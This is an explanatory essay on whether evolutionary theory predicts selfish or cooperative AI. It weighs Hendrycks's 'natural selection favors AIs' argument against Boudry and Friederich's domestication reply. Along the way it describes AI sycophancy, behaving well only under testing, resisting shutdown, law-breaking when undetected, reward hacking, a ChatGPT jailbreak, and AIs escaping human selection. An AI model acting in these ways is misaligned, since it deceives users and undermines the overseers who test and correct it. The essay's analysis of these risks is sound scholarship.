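# Can evolution predict how AI will develop, and what would make an AI selfish or altruistic?

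## Natural selection and its first applications to machines

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because heritable variants leave different numbers of copies or descendants. Charles Darwin set out the idea in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859 to explain how plants and animals come to suit their surroundings, and by 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler had applied it to machines. Butler was half joking, but the idea is more serious now that companies build artificial intelligence (AI) systems in large numbers, develop new ones from old ones, and keep some while dropping the rest. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI researcher Hendrycks (2023) forecasts that competition among companies and militaries will leave selfish systems in the most influential positions, though writers disagree about what "selfish" means for a machine. The philosophers Boudry and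 Friederich use the same small body of evolutionary theory in *The Selfish Machine?* to reply that people do most of the selecting, much as breeders do with dogs.

### Terms for AI systems

A model is a mathematical function, run on a computer, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions, that determine which output each input produces. Training automatically adjusts the weights, over many examples or attempts at tasks, until the outputs score well on some measure. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on much less data, to give it a new skill or manner. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, over many steps to complete a task. An instance is one running copy of a model, and a popular model may have thousands of instances running at once. An open-weight model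 is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can copy, run and fine-tune it.

Copying a model means copying a file of weights. The copy is exact unless somebody alters it, and a fine-tuned version usually keeps most of its parent's abilities. A lineage is a series of models or agents in which later ones derive from earlier ones. In biology, fitness is the rate at which a variant leaves copies or descendants. For an AI system, it means how widely others copy the system, imitate it or build on it.

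### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, usually called variation, differential reproduction and heredity. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates. Parents' contributions to later generations correlate with those of their offspring. Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve while these principles hold.

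The heredity condition had to be revised because a trait can evolve even when fitness itself is not heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, imagines a population in which tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height runs in families, but height makes no difference to reproduction in the next generation. Fitness is not heritable in this population, but average height still rises from the first generation to the second. Lewontin's later version of the condition requires only that the trait be heritable, meaning that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.

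Lewontin's conditions are stated in the vocabulary of biology, but they don't involve genes or require the individuals to be alive. He wrote that "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve." He also noted that inheritance may run through genes or culture, so long as the correlation between parents and offspring exists. Selection doesn't require scarcity either, since two strains of bacteria with more food than they can eat will still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

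His best example comes from the laboratory of Sol Spiegelman, whose team put RNA molecules in a test tube with a copying enzyme and raw material. Copying errors produced variants, and those that the enzyme copied faster took over the mixture. One variant resisted a chemical that slows copying. It doubled every 2.0 minutes when the chemical was present, compared with 4.1 minutes for the original RNA, but both doubled every minute when the chemical was absent. A trait's fitness depends on the environment, and much of the dispute about AI is over which environment AI systems will be selected in.

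### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions give no hint of which trait will spread, or how fast. For that kind of accounting biologists use an equation from George Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, which he offered as part of "a new mathematical treatment of selection in general":

Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the value of some trait, z̄ is its average in the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. An individual leaves w copies, and the population average is w̄. Cov(w,z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies and negative when they leave fewer. E is an average over all parents, and Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its copies.

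Price's equation can be derived by counting copies. A parent with w copies counts w times in the next generation, and its copies have the average trait z + Δz, so the new average is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the old average, z̄, gives the change in the average trait. By the definition of covariance, E(wz)/w̄ − z̄ equals Cov(w,z)/w̄, and the remaining term is E(wΔz)/w̄. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the covariance term selection and the other term transmission.

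Suppose 100 variants of an AI assistant are in use. Fifty are compliant (z = 0) and fifty are pushy (z = 1), meaning they keep pressing a suggestion after the user declines it. Customers copy each compliant variant three times and each pushy variant once, then discard the originals.

| | Compliant | Pushy | Pushy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original variants | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Copies, all exact | 150 | 50 | 0.25 |
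| Copies, if retraining turns a tenth of the compliant ones pushy | 135 | 65 | 0.325 |

The average number of copies, w̄, is 2. The average of w times z is 0.5, because only the pushy half contributes and each of those leaves one copy. The covariance is therefore 0.5 − (2 × 0.5) = −0.5, and dividing by w̄ gives −0.25. With exact copying, Δz is zero everywhere, so the pushy share falls from 0.50 to 0.25.

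Suppose the company then retrains the copies for some other purpose, and this happens to make a tenth of the compliant ones pushy. For each compliant parent Δz is 0.1, so E(wΔz) is 0.5 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.15, and dividing by 2 gives 0.075. The total change is −0.25 + 0.075 = −0.175, so the pushy share falls from 0.5 to only 0.325. If retraining made a third of the compliant copies pushy, the transmission term would rise to 0.25 and exactly cancel the effect of selection, leaving half the assistants pushy even though customers had favoured the compliant ones by three to one.

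Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case from the philosopher Robert Brandon. In a population of twelve, richer individuals leave more offspring and wealth is strongly heritable. On average, 74 per cent of a difference in wealth between parents reappears between their offspring. But offspring also tend to be a little poorer than their parents, and the population ends up exactly as it started. All three of Lewontin's conditions can therefore hold without the population changing.

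Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. Both points seem fair. The equation is a good guard against forgetting the transmission term, but the three copies and the one copy in the example were assumed, and the real figures can only come from observation.

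### How helping others can evolve

Biologists call behaviour altruistic when it lowers the actor's own fitness and raises someone else's, whatever the motive. Natural selection removes such behaviour if individuals meet at random. Suppose a helper has c fewer offspring so that another individual can have b more, where b is greater than c. Individuals who never help still receive help, but they give up no offspring. They therefore leave more offspring than the helpers, who eventually disappear, even though a population of helpers would have grown faster than a population without any.

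In 1964 William Hamilton explained one way that helping can evolve. Relatives tend to carry the same genes, so a gene for helping can spread through the relatives it helps. Hamilton's rule is that helping spreads when rb > c, where b is what the recipient gains, c is what the helper loses, and r is the relatedness of the two parties (one half for full siblings, one eighth for cousins). If b = 3 and c = 1, helping spreads between full siblings, because rb is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, but not between cousins, because rb is 0.125 × 3 = 0.375. In the more general form biologists now use, r measures how much more alike the two parties are than random members of the population.

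Male wild turkeys sometimes court in pairs of brothers, of which only the dominant one mates. Indiana Public Media (2021) reported that the dominant brother fathers seven offspring on average, and a University of Maryland summary of the fieldwork puts the helper's net gain, by Hamilton's rule, at the equivalent of 1.7 offspring. Bourke (2014), in *Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution*, collected twelve field studies with enough data to test the rule, ten of which involved a real sacrifice by the helper. The rule held in five of those ten, and in three more it held only in some years or group sizes. In a drought year, for example, females of one wasp species who joined another's nest did worse than they would have done alone. Of the remaining two cases, one was neutral and the other failed the rule because worker bees lost more by helping than they gained.

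The rule also works in machines. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated groups of eight small robots that searched an arena for food. Thirty-three "genes" set the connections in each robot's neural network, and one of the network's outputs determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or shared it among the other seven. The team ran 500 generations under 25 combinations of relatedness and cost. Sharing spread whenever r exceeded c/b and nearly vanished whenever r fell below it. When the two were equal, the level of sharing drifted around its starting point of one half. The experimenters fixed the costs and benefits themselves and built related groups out of clones, which made the test clean but very different from a market in AI products. Two instances of one model share all their weights, so the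 rule would favour help between them, but it gives neither a reason to help a human being.

In 1971, Robert Trivers proposed that unrelated individuals can come to help each other if they meet repeatedly. He called this reciprocal altruism, and it is also known as direct reciprocity. The standard strategy is tit-for-tat, helping at the first meeting and afterwards doing whatever the partner did last time. Suppose that each act of help gives the partner b and takes c from the helper. Let p be the chance, after each meeting, that the pair will meet again, so that they meet 1/(1 − p) times on average. Two tit-for-tat players each earn b − c per meeting, or (b − c)/(1 − p) in all. A player who never helps a tit-for-tat partner earns b once and then nothing. Tit-for-tat does better when p > c/b, so with b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of meeting again must be more than one in three.

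Direct reciprocity requires some memory of what the partner did. In simulations for the study *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, unrelated robots that could not remember the past evolved to help less often than they would have by chance. Robots with no better memory that always met their own clones evolved to help a great deal. In indirect reciprocity, a helper gains a good reputation and third parties repay the help, so individuals must also watch one another and pass on what they see. Similarly, the chance of knowing a stranger's reputation must exceed c/b. Simple forms exist in other animals, but humans, with language and gossip, are the only species known to practise it in full.

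Group selection can make helpers more common overall even when free riders do better inside every group. Suppose there are two groups of ten. Group A has eight helpers, who leave three offspring each, and two free riders, who leave four each. Group B has two helpers, who leave one each, and eight free riders, who leave two each. Because free riders leave more offspring in both groups, the helpers' share falls from 80 to 75 per cent in A and from 20 to 11 per cent in B. But A grows to 32 members and B only to 18, so the helpers' overall share rises from 50 per cent (10 of 20) to 52 per cent (26 of 50). The gain will not last unless groups keep re-forming or splitting, because free riders continue to spread inside each one. In a simple model with m groups that split on reaching n members, helping evolves if b/c > 1 + n/m, where b is what the recipient gains and c is what the helper loses. Helping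 therefore evolves more easily with many small groups than with a few large ones.

Gardner holds that kin selection (Hamilton's approach) and group selection are two ways of dividing up the same covariance in the Price equation, and that the long quarrel between their supporters was "largely over nothing". Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues argued in 2012 that the two are not equivalent. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) adds terms to the rule for cases where benefits do not simply add up, as when a second helper achieves more than the first did. On this view, the explanation of cooperation depends on the details of each case, which makes it hard to predict the character of future AI systems from the theory alone.

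### Natural and artificial selection

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with farm animals and pigeons, because readers already knew what breeders could do. He divided the breeders' work into two kinds. In methodical selection, the breeder has a standard in mind and chooses parents to reach it. In unconscious selection, people keep and breed from the animals they value most, without intending to change the breed. A man who keeps pointers, for example, breeds from his best dogs because he wants good ones, but over centuries such choices change the breed. Darwin also described two English flocks of Leicester sheep. Their owners had each bred from the same original stock for more than fifty years, and nobody suspected either of mixing in other blood, yet the flocks had come to look like different varieties.

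Domestication, meaning evolution in which people control which individuals reproduce, includes both methodical and unconscious selection, and it does not guarantee a safe result. Both kinds of selection can also occur in AI development. Engineers who train a model to be honest are selecting methodically. Customers who stay with whichever assistant they find most agreeable are selecting unconsciously, and they may change the character of later models without anyone planning it.

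Lewontin's conditions and the Price equation apply to bred populations just as they do to wild ones. Godfrey-Smith argues that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, since preference and choice play a part in much of what biologists call natural selection, with or without humans. Boudry and Friederich accept that bred populations meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but they think the distinction matters for forecasting AI because a selector with foresight, unlike an unthinking environment, can choose docility.

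### From Butler to universal Darwinism

Butler read Darwin while farming sheep in New Zealand, and in 1863 he published "Darwin Among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He wrote that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world", and that humans would be to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". The first evolutionary forecast about machines was therefore that they would domesticate humans. Boudry and Friederich complain that many early predictions of this sort mistook evolution for progress towards perfection, with machines as the next stage. Selection has no such direction. Butler made a better argument in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). He answered the objection that machines cannot reproduce by pointing out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. By the same reasoning, a model that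 people copy has descendants, even if it never copies itself.

Darwin extended his theory to languages in 1871, arguing that words compete to stay in use. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and improving it by trial and error. He likened changes in the machine to mutations and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection, and expected the experimenter to work faster than nature. Programmers later automated much of that judgment with genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, score each one, copy the best with random changes, and repeat. In Darwin's terms this is methodical selection, since a person writes the scoring rule.

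In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the zoologist Richard Dawkins argued that natural selection acts on any replicator, meaning anything that gets copied and whose features affect how often it is copied. His examples included genes and catchy tunes. In a 1983 essay, "Universal Darwinism", he argued that life anywhere in the universe would owe its complex adaptations to natural selection. The philosopher Daniel Dennett added in 1995 that natural selection is an algorithm, a series of simple steps that gives the same result in any medium, just as long division works the same in pencil or ink.

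Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, rejects the requirement that selection involve replicators. He argues that copying need not be faithful, as long as parents and offspring are more alike than individuals picked at random. This looser condition makes the theory easier to apply to AI models that change a good deal in retraining. Schoenmakers, Reydon and Kirschning (2024), in *Evolution at the Origins of Life?*, however, review an objection to describing business firms as evolving populations, as economists and sociologists have done. Reproduction and common descent hold a biological population together, but it is unclear how firms reproduce or what ancestor they share. AI models are somewhere in between. A fine-tuned model has a parent that anyone with the records can identify, while a model trained from scratch using ideas from several rivals has no such parent.

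## The argument that competition will make AI selfish

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote his 2023 paper for a general audience. Its central argument is short:

1. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
3. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish.

He defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. The agent need not intend this, or even know that people exist. This definition is broader than the everyday one, so an AI that takes over a clerk's work and leaves the clerk unemployed has behaved selfishly.

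Many earlier warnings about AI concerned a single powerful system with a badly chosen goal, such as making paperclips. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals would all find survival and resources useful for achieving them, so even the paperclip maker would try to take over the world. Hendrycks doubts that an AI with such a senseless obsession would do well among competitors. He worries instead about a population of AIs in which some spread and others disappear. One careful developer can't remove this danger, because others may build less altruistic agents that outcompete the careful developer's.

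He illustrates the danger with a story he calls speculative. Companies give AI agents small tasks, such as writing emails, and check the results. Months pass without a mistake, so the companies save money by checking less. They hand over whole marketing campaigns, then bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, and any company that holds back falls behind its rivals. Eventually AIs design the next AIs, and people no longer decide which designs survive.

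### Selfishness in nature

The biological half of the argument starts with animals. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers then mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon vanish, since its carriers would have fewer cubs of their own. Cuckoos trick other birds into raising their young, so the cuckoos are free to find food and lay more eggs. Neither animal acts out of malice, and Hendrycks expects that selfish AIs won't either. He also cites the biologist John Maynard Smith on how easily free riders displace altruists.

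He accepts that altruism is also common in nature. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their group, and sterile worker ants spend their lives raising the queen's young. His premise therefore describes a tendency toward selfishness, and he needs a separate argument to show that the conditions that produce altruism among bats and ants would be missing between AIs and people.

### How AI meets Lewontin's conditions

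Hendrycks expects AIs to vary because he expects there to be many of them. Capabilities have improved gradually, so no single system is likely to suddenly pull ahead of all the others, and armies, companies and private users will each want something different. Variety also has practical advantages, since several different models combined usually give more accurate answers than one, and a single flaw is less likely to bring down a mixed population.

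Hendrycks calls the heredity condition "retention", and it requires only that each version resemble the one before it. A developer may fine-tune an old model, or a new model may imitate an old one. Even a model trained from scratch, which may have no identifiable parent, usually reuses the network designs, data and training tasks that worked before. Hendrycks points out that the Price equation requires similarity between versions but not reproduction. His example is the web browser. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for better browsers, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread to a rival without biological reproduction.

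Differences in fitness follow almost at once, since people copy, imitate and use some AIs more than others.

This case is convincing, but similarity alone does not determine how the population will change. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives stricter conditions, adapted from Godfrey-Smith, that would be sufficient for a trait to evolve. Individuals must vary in the trait, the trait must help cause differences in how much information they pass on, and later versions must retain the variation "without developmental bias". Such a bias exists when offspring consistently differ from their parents in one direction. Developers deliberately create one when they retrain each new version to be more honest or more compliant. This bias is part of the transmission term of the Price equation, which could cancel the whole effect of selection in the example of the pushy assistants. Hendrycks lists several ways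 for AIs to pass on information, but he gives no reason to expect that developers' retraining will leave selfish traits unchanged.

### The traits that would spread

Eyes evolved independently in several branches of the animal kingdom, which biologists call convergent evolution. Hendrycks proposes four traits that might converge in AIs in the same way. The most obvious is being useful, because people adopt what helps them. Appearing useful may work just as well. People who rate a model's answers during training reward what they believe to be true, so a model can score better by agreeing with their mistakes. An AI may also last longer if it is hard to remove. A company is more likely to keep a system that its daily work depends on than one that is easy to switch off. Finally, an agent that gains money and influence can achieve more for its owner, which encourages others to adopt it.

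The list includes a trait that people want. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) even argues that selection for usefulness will make AI the opposite of selfish, though rather too eager to please. Hendrycks also says that an AI that does not preserve itself is "by definition" less likely to propagate, but this confuses the survival of an instance with the survival of its lineage. A company can stop an instance at the end of every task and still sell the model to millions of people, and some customers will pay more for a product they can easily stop. Hendrycks partly concedes this in his appendix, where he says that an agent may spread its information best by giving up resources to similar agents, or even by dying for them, so selfishness does not always lead to power-seeking or self-preservation.

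In Hendrycks's best-known example, one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has all the first agent's options and some extra ones. It may seldom use them, but it does better than its rival when breaking the law would help and nobody would notice. He argues that, over time, agents with weaker constraints will generally win.

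How often unscrupulous agents win depends on enforcement. Suppose that breaking a rule would earn a company $1 million and that the fine is $5 million. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the expected fine is $500,000, so an unscrupulous agent gains on average by breaking the rule. If the chance is three in ten, the expected fine is $1.5 million, so an unscrupulous agent that calculates well will obey the law, and one that calculates badly will lose money on average. Customers may also avoid an agent that would cheat them whenever it could get away with it. The example therefore shows only that selfish agents have an advantage where detection is poor.

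*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) suggests how a market can shape agents without anybody intending the result. In the experiment, twenty agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All ran on the same model and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters gave its replacement an altered copy of the instructions used by one of the five most profitable survivors. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. The other paid for any answer but charged for every token (a word or piece of a word) the agent wrote, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Nobody told the agents the rules, so they could not have been scheming.

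Both sides can use this result. Agents need tokens to work out a sum, so a market that charged only for tokens also eliminated most of the correct answers, although nobody had set out to reward wrong ones. The surviving agents collected their fees for answers that were mostly useless, which comes close to selfishness as Hendrycks defines it. But the same procedure with a different payment rule produced very accurate agents. When the experimenters removed agents at random instead of using a market, accuracy went from 38 to 67 per cent, a change small enough to be chance with only ten runs. Competition changed the agents in both markets, and the payment rule determined whether they became more or less accurate.

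### From Deep Blue to deep learning

Hendrycks uses the history of AI to argue that competition is already eroding safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched some 200 million moves per second under explicit rules that people could read. Twenty years later, AlphaZero started with only the basic rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. It could easily have beaten Deep Blue, and the same method also mastered Go, but people cannot read its reasons for a move directly from the program. Large language models then learned arithmetic and coding from text, which nobody had planned. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb, although its developers had tried to prevent such answers.

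According to Hendrycks, developers gained performance at each step but gave up readable rules, separate parts with known functions, and mathematical guarantees, all of which help people keep AI safe. Researchers used to talk about designing AIs and now talk about steering them.

The history shows that developers will trade a system they understand for one that works better, but it is much weaker evidence that AI will become selfish. AlphaZero is harder to explain than Deep Blue but no more inclined to harm anyone. The history also doesn't show how much of this change was due to competition, because deep learning succeeded where older methods failed and would have attracted researchers even without rivals. Developers added some safety measures along the way, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, which chess programs never needed.

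Recommendation algorithms are a better example. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how social media platforms keep and refine the algorithms that hold users' attention longest and drop the others, so the most addictive ones survive. The trait that spreads harms users, though the companies chose to measure success by attention.

The *Overview* also argues that companies can't simply choose unselfish AIs, because they must keep up with their competitors, which leaves people with only "nominal influence" over the selection. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit free of any need to make money, but in 2019 it adopted a "capped-profit" structure to raise capital. Many of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which later decided that it too had to sell products. Both cases show how competition can change a company's plans, but they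 don't show whether the models these companies went on to sell were more selfish than the ones they would otherwise have built.

### Why cooperation would not extend to people

Animals and people often cooperate, so Hendrycks goes through the known reasons for cooperation and argues that each would fail to protect people, or would even work against them.

Reciprocity lasts only while each side has something to offer. An AI about as capable as a person might gain by trading favours with people, but a far more capable one would gain very little, just as people rarely trade favours with ravens. Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation only if the chance of meeting again exceeds c/b. If an AI gives up more by helping people (c) than it gains from their help (b), c/b is greater than one, and even certain future meetings would not be enough. AIs might still cooperate with one another and leave people out.

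Kin selection would lead AIs to favour their relatives, which are other AIs. Hendrycks remarks that people are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and would not want AIs to treat them as people treat cows. He reverses Hamilton's rule, writing that the cost-benefit ratio must be greater than relatedness for altruism to evolve, when relatedness must be greater than the ratio. The correct rule still supports his argument, because kin selection can hardly spread help between AIs and people when their relatedness is close to zero.

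Group selection has a similar drawback. A group that includes people will outcompete a group of only AIs if the people add something to it, and Hendrycks thinks they eventually won't. Selection between groups can also worsen relations between them. Chimpanzees, for example, are generous within their own troop but vicious towards others.

He gives more weight to the hope that cleverer AIs would also be more moral, but finds that it depends on three assumptions: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people, and that AIs would act on them. A powerful AI that became a utilitarian, and so tried to maximise the total pleasure of all sentient beings, might conclude that people use too much space and energy and should be replaced by happy machines. An AI that followed Kant would refuse to lie or kill but might not care whether people's lives went well. The philosopher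 John Rawls proposed choosing the rules of society without knowing one's own place in it, but people who try this rarely consider that they might be a cow, and AIs might overlook people in the same way. Even an AI that knew it was wrong to harm people might do it anyway, as people often do.

Except for the discussion of morality, these arguments describe a time when AIs no longer need anything from people. At present, people supply AI companies with electricity, chips and money, and decide which models to run. As long as they do, an AI that serves people well gains a great deal in return.

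### Proposed remedies

Hendrycks does not think competition will inevitably make AI selfish. He sorts the possible remedies into objectives, internal safety and institutions, and recommends using many together because none is reliable alone.

An objective is the measure that training rewards, and a poorly chosen one can reward the wrong behaviour. Researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle through the same three targets, crashing and catching fire, and scored more than boats that followed the course. Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament" to avoid relying on any one set of values. The AI would simulate delegates for different moral theories and follow the result of their bargaining. Someone who gave utilitarianism a 40 per cent chance of being right would give it 40 per cent of the delegates.

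Better objectives cannot remove behaviour that appears only when an AI is unobserved. Volkswagen installed software that lowered its cars' emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road, and an AI might similarly behave well only during testing. Hendrycks therefore wants safety measures inside the system. Developers could add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions before the agent takes them, and build tools that search the AI's network for dangerous plans. A rule of honesty would offer limited protection, because an AI that sincerely believed its harmful plan was safe could truthfully say so.

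Institutions are meant to deal with many AIs at once. The most unusual proposal is an AI "Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and people that would restrain any single AI trying to seize power. It would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be a disaster if its AIs conspired against people. Hendrycks also calls for safety rules like those for aircraft, and for treaties between countries. Without treaties, a country at war might knowingly accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its AI weapons to avoid certain defeat. He advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, since rights would limit people's power to decide which systems continue.

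### How far the conclusion follows

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, but his premises show only that they may be. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force, and that it tends to produce selfishness when it does. To support his conclusion, he needs to show that selection will probably dominate. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it will, and a 70 per cent chance of selfish AI if it does, then the chance of selfish AI by this route is 35 per cent. That would be alarming enough to justify most of his remedies, but it would not show that selfish AI is likely.

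Hendrycks tries to close the gap by saying that natural selection is certain once Lewontin's conditions hold, and that only its intensity is in question. He expects high intensity if AIs change quickly, differ widely and face strong economic or military competition. But the intensity of selection doesn't determine which traits it favours. Intense selection for accurate arithmetic, for example, produces accurate arithmetic. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI meets the three conditions but object that he then "takes a leap" to selfishness. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model instead of a verbal argument. Researchers have since built some, and in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) selection favours AI that benefits people under some conditions but not others.

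Much of the argument also depends on human control having weakened. The reasons for expecting reciprocity to fail apply only once AIs no longer need people, and the fastest evolution in Hendrycks's story begins only after AIs start to design other AIs. Hendrycks and colleagues concede in the *Overview* that people "would initially select AIs that were cooperative", and say that people would lose control of selection once AIs ran most processes and dealt mainly with one another. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise assumes that people will at first decide which AIs receive computing power.

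The argument therefore depends most on its early step, in which people still choose but choose badly. Companies would have to prefer agents that need less supervision, fail to notice the deceptive ones, and become too dependent on them to change course, all before any serious failure made them stop. Hendrycks gives good reasons to think that competition pushes companies in this direction. His conclusion is only as likely as competition outweighing the opposing pressure from customers, courts and regulators, and he doesn't show that it does.

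### Later versions of the argument

Hendrycks has restated the argument several times with varying confidence, but has kept both premises. In the magazine article *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, published two months after the paper, Hendrycks (2023) predicted that people would select against AIs that are easy to turn off, but added that "as of now, we are still in command." In his lecture slides on the argument, he claims more boldly that advanced AIs "will be selfish" because natural selection "will dominate", although the premise beneath that claim is only that it may.

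In his 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks is milder about cooperation. He writes that reciprocity, kin selection, group selection and institutions could each encourage AIs to cooperate in some circumstances, though none is foolproof and several could still turn AIs against people. For instance, AIs with a reputation system might help one another, or they might use the threat of a bad reputation for extortion. But the forecast has not changed, and *Evolutionary Pressures*, a study page on the book's website, says people should expect selfish AI systems "by default".

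In *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026), Hendrycks returned to the danger of utilitarian reasoning, this time in people. He warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs.

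## The argument that human selection works like domestication

Hendrycks's argument is weakest for the period when people still decide which AI systems to copy. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich focus on this period in their reply, *The Selfish Machine?* They compare AI development to dog breeding, in which people have usually favoured obedience over aggression.

An older argument against fearing AI was that it doesn't evolve. In a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI can be intelligent without wanting to survive or dominate anybody, because it wasn't shaped by the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct. Boudry and Friederich can't use this argument, because they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions. They have to show that a population can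 meet those conditions without becoming selfish.

### Darwinian spaces

The main tool in this argument is the "Darwinian space" from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Populations that meet Lewontin's conditions still differ in many ways, and each difference is a dimension of this space. Typical wild species lie in one corner, and less typical cases lie further away. Empires, for example, expand at the expense of weaker ones but don't have offspring, and most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating. The further AI lies from typical wild species, the less we can learn about it from animals such as lions and cuckoos.

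One dimension is how accurately variants are copied. Selection requires copying that is accurate enough to preserve successful variants, with occasional errors that create new ones. When a cell copies its DNA, it initially gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, but proofreading and repair reduce the error rate to one in 10 billion or less. Computers copy model weights almost perfectly, so copying errors will create hardly any variation among AIs. New variants come from retraining and redesign, which can change a lot at once. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't make clear whether AI's mutations will be accidental or deliberate, or large or small.

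Another dimension is the smoothness of the fitness landscape. On a smooth landscape, a small change in an organism makes a small difference to its fitness, so a lineage can improve by many tiny steps. On a rugged one, a lineage may get stuck with a mediocre design because every small change makes it worse. Wild populations can't plan a way around this, but engineers can abandon a design and build a different one from scratch. Training improves a model's weights in small steps, but engineers choose the starting design and the score to optimize.

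Inheritance can be vertical, from parents to offspring, or horizontal, between members of different lineages. Vertical inheritance produces a family tree with separate branches. In AI the branches are tangled, because companies borrow one another's methods and anyone can build on an open-weight model. Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection "loses traction" as the branches tangle. But bacteria also exchange genes between lineages, which helps them evolve resistance to antibiotics. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the biologist Rob Brooks points out that a lineage that borrows genes does not have to wait for the right mutation. Horizontal inheritance makes AI less like a typical animal species, but it could spread a harmful trait faster.

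Godfrey-Smith also asks how much success depends on an individual's own features. A model may spread, for example, because its owner already supplies a customer's email and spreadsheets. Such selection would do little to change the character of later models.

Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the directedness of variation and selection. Aircraft designers direct variation when they use aerodynamics to predict which wing will work, instead of trying wings at random. Breeders direct selection when they decide which animals will have young, even if they can't control how the young turn out. Directed selection matters more, because whoever chooses the variants determines which traits spread. AI developers direct both, though they understand their models much less well than aircraft designers understand wings.

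### Dogs and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich's central objection is that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" for two different processes. He shows that AI undergoes natural selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, which covers bred animals such as poodles as well as wild ones such as wolves. He then relies on the tendency of natural selection to produce selfishness, but his evidence comes from animals that evolved blindly, meaning that no intelligent agent chose which of them would reproduce. Hendrycks deliberately sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection. Boudry and Friederich agree that populations evolve under both, but they argue that whether a population becomes selfish depends on which kind of selection it undergoes.

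Dogs meet all three of Lewontin's conditions: they vary in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. But people have often killed dogs that attacked them, or kept those dogs from breeding, and most breeds are now friendly and obedient. Some breeders of pit bull terriers and rottweilers instead selected for dogs that would attack other animals or strangers. Lewontin's conditions hold equally for both kinds of dog, so we can't use them to predict which kind will result without also knowing what the breeders want.

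This is why Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army that kept only its deadliest AI weapons would fully control their reproduction, so the weapons would count as domesticated despite being deadly. Some fighting dogs, such as the American Bully XL, are dangerous even to their owners. Domestication also comes in degrees. Most house cats choose their own mates, and cattle still kick when people try to slaughter them because thousands of years of breeding haven't removed their self-preservation instinct.

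At present, people decide which AI systems to build and release, and GPT-5 did not evolve from GPT-4 through natural selection. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to remove systems that seem selfish or deceitful. They cite the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who predicted in 2015 that systems that serve people slightly better will multiply in each generation.

One could describe even domestication in terms of selfish replicators, by saying that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate people into breeding more cocker spaniels by making them cute. Boudry and Friederich don't call this description false, but they find it misleading because human taste already explains the floppy ears. They call an AI agent selfish only if it understands its own situation and has its own survival as an unconditional goal, whatever its designers want. Hendrycks's broader definition requires no such goal,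 so the two sides are partly forecasting different things. For example, an addictive chatbot that did not have survival as a goal would confirm Hendrycks's forecast without contradicting Boudry and Friederich's.

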